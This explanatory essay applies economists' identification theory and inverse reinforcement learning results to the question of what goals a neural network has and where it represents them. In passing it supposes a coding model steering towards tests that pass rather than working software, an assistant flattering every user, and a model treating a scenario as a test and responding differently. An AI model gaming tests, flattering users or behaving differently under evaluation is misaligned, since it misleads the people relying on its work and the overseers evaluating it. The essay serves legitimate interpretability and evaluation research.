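# Identifying where a neural network represents its goals from behaviour, fine-tuning and internal interventions

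## The question, and what identification means in economics

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers using examples or rewards. Many trained networks now act as agents, choosing sequences of actions that tend to bring about some outcome, such as a finished game level or a repaired piece of software. People readily say that such a network has a goal. It is harder to find out what the goal is and which part of the network represents it, because training shapes only what the network does, and many different goals, in many different places, would lead to the same behaviour.

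About a century ago, economists faced a problem of the same form when they tried to work out from market prices how buyers and sellers would respond to a change. They developed the theory of identification, which states what a given kind of evidence could establish if the supply of it were unlimited, and which assumptions that requires. The theory is useful for neural networks because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a network learns and not what it learns. In this survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks, they use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what these systems can do and what anyone understands of how they do it.

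### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into one output number, called its activation, which it passes to the next layer. A weight is therefore the strength of a single connection. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input, so a network that processes two different sentences uses the same weights for both but produces different activations.

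Training starts from random weights. In its simplest form, it compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions without a desired output to copy, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and training changes the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward is applied from outside the network to adjust its weights, and a network can learn to earn it reliably without representing it.

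Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network (a "model") on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to change one thing about a model and see what else changes. That second use makes it a candidate for the kind of experiment economists call an instrument.

### Content and location

The content of a goal is what the model steers towards. A coding model that makes software pass its tests may be steering towards software that works or towards tests that pass, and these outcomes can differ when a test is badly written. The location of a goal is the part of the network that holds it, which could be a single unit, a direction in the activations of one layer, a set of weights in the middle layers, or something spread across the whole network. Goal-relevant state is whatever in the weights or activations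 makes the model steer towards one outcome and not another.

Such state can be in the weights, which are the same for every input, or in the activations, which vary with the input. An assistant that flatters every user, whatever the request, has that disposition in its weights. If a user asks the same assistant for the cheapest flight and then, in a new conversation, for the fastest, the weights are the same for both requests, so the difference between the two aims must be in the activations. The weights still determine how an instruction becomes an aim. A claim about where a goal is located is incomplete unless it specifies whether it is about the weights or the activations.

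A researcher can learn what a network's goal is without learning where the network represents it, or the reverse. Someone who watches a colleague go to the coffee machine every morning learns something about the colleague's goal, but not where the brain represents it. Conversely, a researcher might find that damaging one layer stops a model from pursuing any goal, and still not know what goal it had been pursuing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, make the same distinction for mechanistic explanations in general, between the "what", which is the algorithm the network carries out, and the "where", which is the part of the network that carries it out. They borrow the idea of identifiability from statistics to ask whether the usual tests of such explanations leave only one candidate for each.

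The word "goal" here assumes that something in the network is stable enough to deserve the name, but not that the network wants or feels anything. Evidence about which goal a model has usually depends on this assumption, but a bundle of unrelated habits could also produce purposeful-looking behaviour over some range of situations.

### One market, many demand curves

In a hypothetical fish market, buyers will take q = 12 − 2p tonnes a day at a price of p dollars a kilo. Fishermen will bring q = p + z tonnes, where z measures how calm the sea has been. The price settles where the two amounts are equal. When z = 0, 12 − 2p = p, so p = 4 and q = 4.

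An economist who does not know these equations wants to learn how strongly buyers react to price, perhaps because the city is considering a tax on fish. She visits the market on many days with z = 0 and records four tonnes at four dollars each time. The true demand curve passes through that point, but so does q = 4 − b(p − 4) for any positive b, including q = 8 − p and q = 16 − 3p. Each of these curves would produce exactly the records she has, so she would learn nothing from more days with z = 0 that she had not learned from the first.

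More data would make her estimate less uncertain if sample size were the problem, but here the estimate has nothing to converge on. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated the two difficulties by supposing that the economist had unlimited observations, and so knew their probability distribution exactly, and then asking what she could infer about the equations behind it. Identification fails for whatever she still could not infer. The modern definition is the same in substance. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks whether we would know the unknown quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come, and adds that this question logically precedes any estimation.

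In a real market, both curves also shift from day to day for unrecorded reasons, so the observations form a cloud around the equilibrium. Koopmans showed that this noise does not help identify the demand curve. He imagined a prankster who multiplies the true demand equation by 2/3 and the true supply equation by 1/3, adds them, and presents the sum as the demand equation. In the fish market with z = 0, the true equations are q + 2p = 12 and q − p = 0, and the mixture is q + p = 8, or q = 8 − p, which slopes downwards as a demand curve should. Any data that satisfy the two true equations with noise also satisfy the mixture, because its noise term is the same weighted sum of theirs.

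In economics, a structure is a full hypothesis about what produces the data, with every number filled in. In the market example, it consists of one demand curve, one supply curve and a distribution for the unrecorded shifts. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defines two structures S and S* as observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of the observed variables, H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y. The assumptions determine which structures are admissible. (Economists call the set of admissible structures a "model", which is different from the machine-learning meaning.) Data and assumptions together identify a feature of the true structure if the feature has the same value in every admissible structure that is observationally equivalent to the true one.

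Evidence can therefore identify a feature of a structure without identifying the whole structure. Koopmans gives an example in which demand depends on price, this year's income and last year's income, and every variable in the supply equation also appears in the demand equation. No amount of data can then identify the effect of price on demand, but the data can identify the ratio between the effects of the two incomes, because every demand equation consistent with the model and the data scales both effects by the same factor. For a neural network, a structure is a goal together with the place that represents it, so evidence might identify what the goal is without identifying where it is represented, or the reverse.

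### Weather as an instrument

When the sea is calm, z = 3 and the fishermen bring more fish at any price. The market settles where 12 − 2p = p + 3, so the economist records p = 3 and q = 6. The line through her two points has slope (6 − 4)/(3 − 4) = −2, which is the true slope of demand.

She can read the line as a demand curve only because demand stayed fixed while supply shifted. If she drops that assumption, the prankster can again pass off a mixture of the two equations as demand. The supply equation is now q − p = z, and mixing it with demand in the old proportions gives q = 8 − p + z/3. This false demand equation fits both days, giving q = 4 when z = 0 and p = 4, and q = 6 when z = 3 and p = 3. But the term z/3 would mean that buyers want more fish at the same price because the sea has been calm, and she has assumed that the weather doesn't affect demand. Any mixture that uses some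 of the supply equation contains z, so this assumption rules out every candidate except the true demand curve.

That assumption is an exclusion restriction: the source of variation affects the outcome only through the variable under study, here the price. A source of variation that satisfies it, moves the variable under study and is as good as random is an instrument. Girard and Guyonvarch (2023), in *Bridging Methodologies*, state the conditions with an example about schooling. To learn what education does for wages, one cannot simply compare people with more and less of it, since motivation affects both. Economists have used the distance from a person's home to the nearest college instead. The three conditions are then

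- exclusion: for a given amount of schooling d, the wage would be the same whatever the distance, Y(z, d) = Y(z′, d);
- independence: distance is unrelated to how much schooling people would choose and what they would earn under each possible value;
- relevance: distance does change how much schooling people get.

Relevance can be checked in the data. Koopmans noted that if rainfall in his example has no influence on supply, observing it teaches us nothing about demand. Exclusion can't be checked the same way, because it concerns the wages people would have earned if they had lived at a different distance from a college. If colleges tend to be in towns with better jobs, distance affects wages by a second route, and a sample of any size can look just as it would if exclusion held. A second instrument provides a partial check. If the price of boat fuel also shifts only supply, it gives another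 estimate of the demand slope, and a disagreement between the two estimates would show that some assumption is false. Agreement would not prove the assumptions true, because both instruments could fail in the same way.

Two limits apply to any later use of this method. First, the weather identifies only the curve it does not shift, which is demand. Supply remains unidentified, because q = 2.5p − 6 + 1.5z fits the calm day, the ordinary day and all other days just as well as the true q = p + z. To identify supply, the economist needs something that affects buyers but not fishermen, such as consumers' income in Koopmans's treatment. Second, the fish market had the same demand slope every day, whereas the effect of schooling differs from person to person. The distance instrument therefore gives the average effect only for people whose schooling it changed, and Girard and Guyonvarch add the further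 condition that it pushes nobody in the opposite direction.

The fish market has a real counterpart in *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014), which uses data that the economist Kathryn Graddy collected on one dealer's whiting sales at the Fulton fish market in New York, covering 111 days between December 1991 and May 1992. A direct regression of quantity on price, both in logarithms, gives a slope of −0.54, which would mean that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by about 5.4 per cent. But if the unrecorded shifts in supply and demand are uncorrelated, this slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the two curves and describes neither. Using the weather at sea as the instrument, by comparing the 32 stormy days with the other 79, gives a slope of −1.08, twice as steep. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.46. Data from more days would make both estimates more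 precise, but the direct regression would still mix the two curves.

### When the assumptions leave a range

Suppose the economist is not sure of her exclusion restriction. A calm sea may go with fine weather in town, and fine weather may bring out more buyers. She writes demand as q = a − bp + ez, where e, the direct effect of the weather on buyers, is zero or more. Her two days give a − 4b = 4 and a − 3b + 3e = 6, and subtracting one from the other leaves

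b + 3e = 2.

If e = 0, then b = 2 as before. If she knows only that e is not negative and that demand slopes downwards, b can be any number above 0 and up to 2. This range is the identified set, meaning all the values of b compatible with the data and the assumptions. She has partial identification because the set contains many values but still rules some out. For example, buyers cannot be cutting their purchases by more than two tonnes for each extra dollar. If she has reason to believe that e is at most 1/3, the set shrinks to 1 ≤ b ≤ 2. Narrowing it further would take another assumption or another kind of data, since more days at the market would not change it.

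The economist Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. According to Lewbel's survey, instrumental variables were first used to address this problem in an appendix to Wright's 1928 book. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo recast economic theories as statements about the joint probability distribution of observable variables, so no observation can separate two theories that imply the same distribution. Koopmans and others around the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute, developed this into a general vocabulary of structures and equivalence. Scattered results on bounds go back at least as far, but *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) dates the systematic study of partial identification to Charles Manski's work from 1989 onwards.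 Researchers in this field start from what the data show with almost no assumptions, then add assumptions step by step and report how far each one shrinks the identified set. They may end up with a single answer, but that is not their aim.

The order of work matters because researchers are tempted to reverse it and choose assumptions to make the interesting quantity identifiable. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against this. They wanted assumptions to come from prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps from simplicity. If an economist assumes that buyers ignore the weather only because she would otherwise have no estimate, she has learned nothing about buyers.

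Interpretability researchers seldom state their assumptions in this form. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed for its causal claims to follow. Five treated a validation score, such as how faithfully a proposed mechanism reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it settled the causal question, and three more did so in part. The ten papers were not a random sample, and only one person coded them. A second check, of 30 papers by two coders, also found no such section, but the coders used only titles, abstracts and publication details, where it would be unlikely to appear. The counts are therefore weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu's logical point, that "Validation is not identification", does not depend on them. The forged curve q = 8 − p fits every ordinary day at the fish market exactly, so it would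 get a perfect validation score on those days.

### A corridor with a coin

The same concepts apply to an agent small enough to write down in full. It stands in the middle of a corridor, and a coin lies at one end. Let c = +1 if the coin is on the right and c = −1 if it is on the left. Inside the agent are two units with activations h1 and h2, and it goes right with probability

P(right) = (1 + h1 + h2)/2.

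It always goes right if the activations add up to +1, always goes left if they add up to −1, and is equally likely to go either way if they add up to 0.

The agent's goal enters through a value g, which is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left". The goal's content could be either g = c, so that the agent steers towards the coin, or g = +1 always, so that it steers right wherever the coin is. There are three candidates for the goal's location: unit 1 holds all, half or none of g, and unit 2 holds the rest. Each combination of content and location is a structure, so there are six structures.

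| Content of the goal | Location of the goal | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (g = c) | all in unit 1 | c | 0 |
| Coin (g = c) | all in unit 2 | 0 | c |
| Coin (g = c) | half in each | c/2 | c/2 |
| Right (g = +1) | all in unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right (g = +1) | all in unit 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right (g = +1) | half in each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This agent's weights determine which row of the table it is in, and that row is the same on every run. On each run, the row and the coin's position together determine the activations h1 and h2.

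In training the coin is always on the right, so c = +1 and the goal value is +1 under either content. The two activations add up to 1 however the units divide that value, and the agent goes right with probability 1. All six structures therefore behave identically on every training run, just as the infinitely many demand curves did on every day with z = 0.

The investigator in this example knows more than she would about a real network. She knows that there is a goal, that it is one of two, that two units represent it together, and what rule they use to turn it into a choice. Each of these is an assumption in Koopmans's sense, and each excludes some structures before she collects any evidence. For example, the table omits an agent that goes to whatever is shiny and one with a third unit that stays inactive until the coin moves, although both would also perform perfectly in training.

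## What choices reveal about the content of a goal

If the investigator moves the coin to the left end of the corridor, an agent that steers towards the coin goes left, and an agent that always steers right still goes right. One new observation therefore identifies the content of the goal. It does not rule out any of the three locations, because the agent makes the same choices however the two units divide the goal value between them. The observation is enough to identify the content only because the table listed just two candidates. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, allow any reward function.

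A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent can take. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. The main theorems assume that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment exactly, so more data could not help.

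### Different rewards, same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the basic difficulty in 2000: a constant reward rationalises any behaviour. If every state pays the same amount, all policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

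(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π is the matrix under the policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected total discounted reward from each state. The inequality therefore means that the agent's chosen action always leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to. The rewards that satisfy it form the identified set. R = 0 always satisfies it, so observing the agent in more environments can shrink the set but can't rule out R = 0.

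A constant reward explains very little, since it would make the opposite behaviour optimal too. We can rule it out by assuming instead that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and has some preference between actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), a rule also known as a softmax. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and β sets how sharply its choices respond to value. Under a constant reward, all action values are equal, so the agent would choose uniformly at random and show no preference.

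Potential shaping survives even this assumption. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero for a state that ends the episode) and define a new reward for moving from s to s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first addition is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, is γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)). The γΦ(s₁) in the first cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so every action value at s falls by the same amount, Φ(s).

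For example, suppose two actions at s have values 5 and 3, and Φ(s) = 2. Subtracting Φ(s) gives new values of 3 and 1. The gap is still 2, so an optimal agent makes the same choice, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 still takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

The two rewards can nevertheless look like different goals. Suppose the agent is on square A, square B is next to it, and the coin is just beyond B. The original reward is 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5, the shaped reward gives 0.45 for stepping from A to B, 0.5 for stepping from B to the coin, and −0.5 for stepping back from B to A. Walking from A to the coin has a discounted return of 0.9 under both rewards, and no choice the agent makes in this corridor could distinguish them, but someone who read the shaped reward's values might conclude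 that the agent values being on B for its own sake.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat every source of data as a function f that turns a reward into observations. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂), which is observational equivalence in Koopmans's sense. For each source, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, even if the data were unlimited.

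| What the observer sees | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that keep its average the same |
| Noisy comparisons between whole courses of action | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
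| Noisy comparisons between fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons between fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, a judge who compares fragments worth 5 and 3 prefers the better one 88 per cent of the time, but only 73 per cent if they are worth 5 and 4. An observer can therefore estimate the size of the gap from how often the judge errs, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only which fragment is better. Noise did not help to identify demand in the fish market, but it helps here because the observer is assumed to know the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on that assumption.

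How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. All the rewards consistent with a Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities rank every possible policy in the same order in the environment where the observer collected them, so the ambiguity is harmless there. Optimal behaviour reveals less, because it identifies the best policy but usually not the ranking of the others. It therefore does not show what the agent would choose if its first choice were unavailable. Even rewards that rank all policies the same way in one environment can favour different actions in another, where actions have different effects.

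Combining two sources of data can leave less ambiguity about a goal than either source alone, provided each rules out some goals that the other allows. Within a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments.

### When the observer has the wrong model of the agent

To infer a reward from choices, an observer must assume a rule that connects them, such as optimality or Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far the agent can depart from the assumed rule before the inference fails. If the observer assumes optimality, no departure is safe. If she assumes Boltzmann rationality, she still finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and its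 best actions most often. But to rank all policies correctly, she can be wrong only about β, the parameter that sets how strongly the agent favours better actions.

A small mistake about the discount factor can be much more damaging. Suppose that the agent's γ is 0.90 and the observer believes it is 0.91. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping at 0.90 produce identical behaviour, so she infers the same reward from both. But at 0.91 the shaping no longer cancels, because

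0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless when γ = 0.91, but the last term acts as a real reward or penalty for entering s′. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this term can outweigh everything else. For example, if Φ(s′) = 1,000, the penalty is 10. The two rewards may then be far apart, and a single inferred reward cannot be close to both. Skalse and Abate prove that the error can be about half the largest possible distance between two rewards, however small the mistake about γ. The same is true of mistakes about how the environment responds to actions.

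These theorems show that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of the agent can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They don't show that the typical error is large. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models of the agent produced large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

### Separating reward from irrationality

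One response is to infer the agent's decision rule along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They call the decision rule a planner, p. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's competence and biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

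Such a pair exists for every possible reward, because one conceivable planner returns π whatever the reward is. An agent that always walks to the coin could have any of these pairs:

- a reward for reaching the coin and a planner that maximises reward;
- a penalty for reaching the coin and a planner that minimises reward;
- no reward at all and a planner that always returns "walk to the coin";
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes in the current state, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

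More environments need not help, since each of these pairs can be extended to cover whatever the agent does there.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying p to R in any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, and this step takes little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program also turns the policy into the third or fourth pair on the list, so these empty explanations are always among the simplest. The second pair is the first with both signs reversed, which takes very little code, so the two are about equally simple and we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

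Code length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a reasonable language in which these few operations take little code. They also conjecture, on informal grounds, that the pair people would judge correct is much more complex than the empty ones, because it must record how strongly each bias acts in each situation. A preference for simplicity fails to pick out the right pair even if this conjecture is false, and favours the wrong pairs if it is true.

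Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a few weak assumptions of this kind, combined with enough data, would suffice. For example, an observer might assume that the agent is close to rational and let the data correct the details. Another approach is to learn the planner (the agent's decision rule) and the reward in two separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and others tried this in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties.

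For a language model, the two-step approach might mean first giving it tasks with stated goals and measuring how it pursues those goals, then using the result to interpret its behaviour when nobody has stated a goal. This would work only if the model adopted the stated goals and pursued any other goals in the same way.

Defining a goal as whatever a system steers towards also removes part of the problem. An agent that reliably reaches coins then has the coin as its goal, and saying that it wants to avoid coins but always acts against that wish describes the same behaviour. The difference matters more for people, whose wishes count even when they act against them. But the definition doesn't settle whether an agent that misses one coin in ten is making mistakes or has a goal that excludes some coins.

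### Patience and preference

How much weight an agent gives to later outcomes is part of the content of its goal. A coding model that steers only towards passing the next test has a different goal from one that steers towards software that still works next year. Economists study this weighting in dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options. Each choice gives her some immediate utility and affects the situation in which she chooses next. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) starts from results by Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly, so choices alone cannot separate how much a person values later outcomes from which outcomes she prefers.

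In a simplified example, a person decides whether to invest, and the logarithm of her odds of investing is u + γD. Here u is the immediate utility of investing compared with not investing, D is the future gain, and γ is the weight she gives that gain. Suppose her later choices reveal that D = 4, and the log-odds are 1. Then u = 1 − 4γ. Her choices are consistent with γ = 0.5 and finding investing mildly unpleasant (u = −1), or with γ = 0.9 and finding it much more unpleasant (u = −2.6).

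An exclusion restriction can help, as it did in the fish market. Suppose that in a second situation investing is just as unpleasant, but the future gain is only 2 and the log-odds are 0. Then u + 4γ = 1 and u + 2γ = 0, so γ = 0.5 and u = −1. Abbring and Daljord describe a real case from American prescription-drug insurance. Patients paid 25 per cent of the cost while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A drug presumably benefits a patient equally whether she has already spent $1,000 or $2,400, but at $2,400 another purchase could push her into paying the full cost. If patients cut back as they approach the $2,510 threshold, they are looking ahead.

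Abbring and Daljord showed that a restriction of this kind does not generally identify the discount factor, γ, although economists had often assumed that it does. When choices continue indefinitely, the future gain itself depends on γ, so a small γ with a large difference in future gains can produce the same behaviour as a large γ with a small difference. In one of their numerical examples, γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit the data perfectly, yet an outcome three periods away would count for about 4 per cent of its value at 0.34 and 86 per cent at 0.95. If the data contain some relevant variation, the restriction does reduce the identified set to a finite number of values, apart from any very close to 1. In some special cases, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, only one value remains.

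Economic theory can also restrict the shape of utility. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that assumptions such as "a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability" become equations or inequalities in the discount factor. Equations can narrow it to one or a few values, while inequalities give bounds. They applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, the profitability assumption alone put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. These bounds exclude the values between 0.9 and 0.99 that most studies assume.

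People may also give extra weight to the present. In a common model, next period's utility has weight bγ, the following period's has bγ², and so on, with b below 1 if the person has a present bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that choices alone again identify neither b nor γ, while two exclusion restrictions leave a finite set of possible pairs. However, b and γ affect behaviour in almost the same way, so realistic amounts of data give a good estimate of their product but poor estimates of each. More data would help, but Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for reversals, as when someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year.

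Such reversals make it unclear what the person's goal is. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent that divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it joins. Once it has joined, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts in this or any other non-exponential way, its behaviour generally does not reveal enough about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

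### An observer who designs the environments

The strongest positive result comes from Amin and Singh, who let the observer choose the environments. They separate two reasons why a reward can remain unknown. First, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes what is optimal, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices in every possible environment. Second, rewards that differ in other ways may still lead to the same choices in the environments tried so far. Amin and Singh proved that a suitable choice of environments removes the second kind of uncertainty to any desired precision.

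Their procedure begins by pairing up the states. In each state of a pair, the agent can either stay for ever or switch to the other state, so its choice reveals which of the two has the higher reward. The observer discards the state with the lower reward from each pair and repeats until she has found the best state, then finds the worst in the same way. In each remaining state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that moves it permanently to either the best or the worst state with known probabilities. Suppose the worst state has a reward of 0, the best has 1, and the state in question has 0.7. The agent refuses a 50 per cent chance of the best state, accepts 75 per cent and refuses 62.5 per cent, and each answer halves the range that can contain the reward.

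The observer can run these searches for all states at once. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). For 1,000 states, the observer needs about ten rounds to find the best state, about ten to find the worst, and ten more to measure all the other rewards to within a thousandth.

Amin and Singh also studied an observer with less control, who could only place walls in a simulated ten-by-ten maze. The largest reward was 10, and even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, so one environment can leave a lot of uncertainty about the rewards.

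The full result rests on several assumptions, and a language model meets some of them better than others:

- **The agent acts optimally.** This is how Amin and Singh avoid the problem of separating reward from irrationality. A language model makes mistakes and often chooses its words partly at random, so the observer would need a correct model of its errors instead.
- **The reward depends only on the current state, and the observer has a complete list of states.** The first half excludes potential shaping, which depends on two states unless Φ is the same everywhere. For a language model no such list exists. An observer who did not think to distinguish working software from software that passes its tests could not discover which of them the model steers towards.
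- **The observer can make actions have any consequences she likes.** In simulated tasks this is largely true. A researcher can script what follows each action, restart the model and run as many copies as she needs.
- **The agent knows those consequences.** A language model has to work them out from its input. If it treats a scenario as a test, it is responding to a different environment from the one the researcher designed.
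- **The observer sees the whole policy.** She can sample a model's choices far more often than a psychologist can observe a mouse, though never for every possible input.
- **The reward is not constant, and is the same in every environment.** A language model's may well change, because its input can alter its aim, as the two flight requests did.

The requirement that the reward stay the same is an exclusion restriction, meaning that a change of environment may affect the agent's choices only by changing what its actions lead to, not what it steers towards. Both kinds of change reach a language model through the text it reads, so the restriction is hard to defend. Trying many environments provides a partial check, as adding a second instrumental variable does. If only a constant reward fits all the choices, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

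## Bounds on what an agent will do when its goal is not pinned down

Even unlimited data on an agent's choices can be consistent with several rewards, and these may favour different actions in a new environment. A developer about to release a model may not need to decide between them, because she may only need to know that the model will not do certain things. Partial identification suits this question because it gives a range of possible behaviour, which can exclude the outcomes she fears even if it leaves much else uncertain.

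### Filling in the missing outcomes

Suppose 60 per cent of a hospital's patients took a drug, half of those who took it recovered, and we want to know what share of all patients would have recovered if everyone had taken it. The patients who took the drug and recovered make up 30 per cent of the total. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40 per cent would have recovered on the drug, so the answer lies between 30 and 70 per cent. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an essay on econometrics, credits these worst-case bounds to a 1990 paper by Charles Manski. They require no assumption about why some patients took the drug, and their width equals the share of patients whose outcome on the drug is unknown.

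The same reasoning bounds the recovery rate without the drug. If a quarter of the patients who did not take it recovered, those who recovered make up 10 per cent of all patients, so between 10 and 70 per cent would have recovered if nobody had taken it. The drug's effect on the recovery rate therefore lies between 30 − 70 = −40 and 70 − 10 = +60 percentage points. This is half the range possible without data, −100 to +100, but it does not show whether the drug helps. For a yes-or-no outcome, these bounds are always 100 points apart and include zero. The textbook chapter *When Point Identification Fails* warns that they are often too wide to be informative.

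An instrumental variable can narrow these bounds. Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients to a drug that nobody else can get, and one in ten of those assigned to it don't take it. In the group assigned to the drug, 60 per cent take it and recover, while 40 per cent of the other group recover. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so between 60 and 70 per cent of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and 40 per cent would if nobody did. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by between 20 and 30 percentage points, provided that assignment affects recovery only through the drug.

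The calculation is harder when patients in both groups can ignore their assignment. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl solved it in 1997 by sorting patients into 16 types, one for each combination of four possible responses to the assignment and four possible responses to the drug. They then found the largest and smallest effects among all the mixtures of types that reproduce the data. These bounds are tight, meaning that narrowing them requires more data or another assumption. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues extend this work in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* by using other information about each patient.

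### Predicting an agent after a shift

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this reasoning to an AI agent. An observer has watched the agent in its training environment and wants to predict what it will do after a shift, meaning a change in that environment. She doesn't know what the agent expects in the new situation. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent's expectations come from an internal world model, which they represent as a structural causal model. This is a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from other variables and unobserved factors. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

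They make three main assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility Y, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the decision with the highest expected Y according to its world model.
- The agent is "grounded" in the training environment. For every decision d, its world model gives each combination of variables the probability it really has there.
- The observer has unlimited data on what follows each decision in training, but knows neither the true equations nor the agent's.

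Grounding is plausible for an agent that has had thorough reinforcement learning in the environment. It does not determine what the agent expects elsewhere, because different equations can give the same probabilities in training and different ones after an intervention. The equations also describe what the agent expects but not how the network computes those expectations, so these results give no evidence about where the network represents its goals.

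The agent's preference gap between decisions d and d* is the difference in expected utility after the shift, according to its world model:

Δ = E[Y | shift, d, c] − E[Y | shift, d*, c].

Here c is the context, meaning whatever the agent observes before it decides. The observer cannot compute Δ, but she can find its range over all grounded world models. The agent is weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one decision because it is best under none of these models. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out every decision but one.

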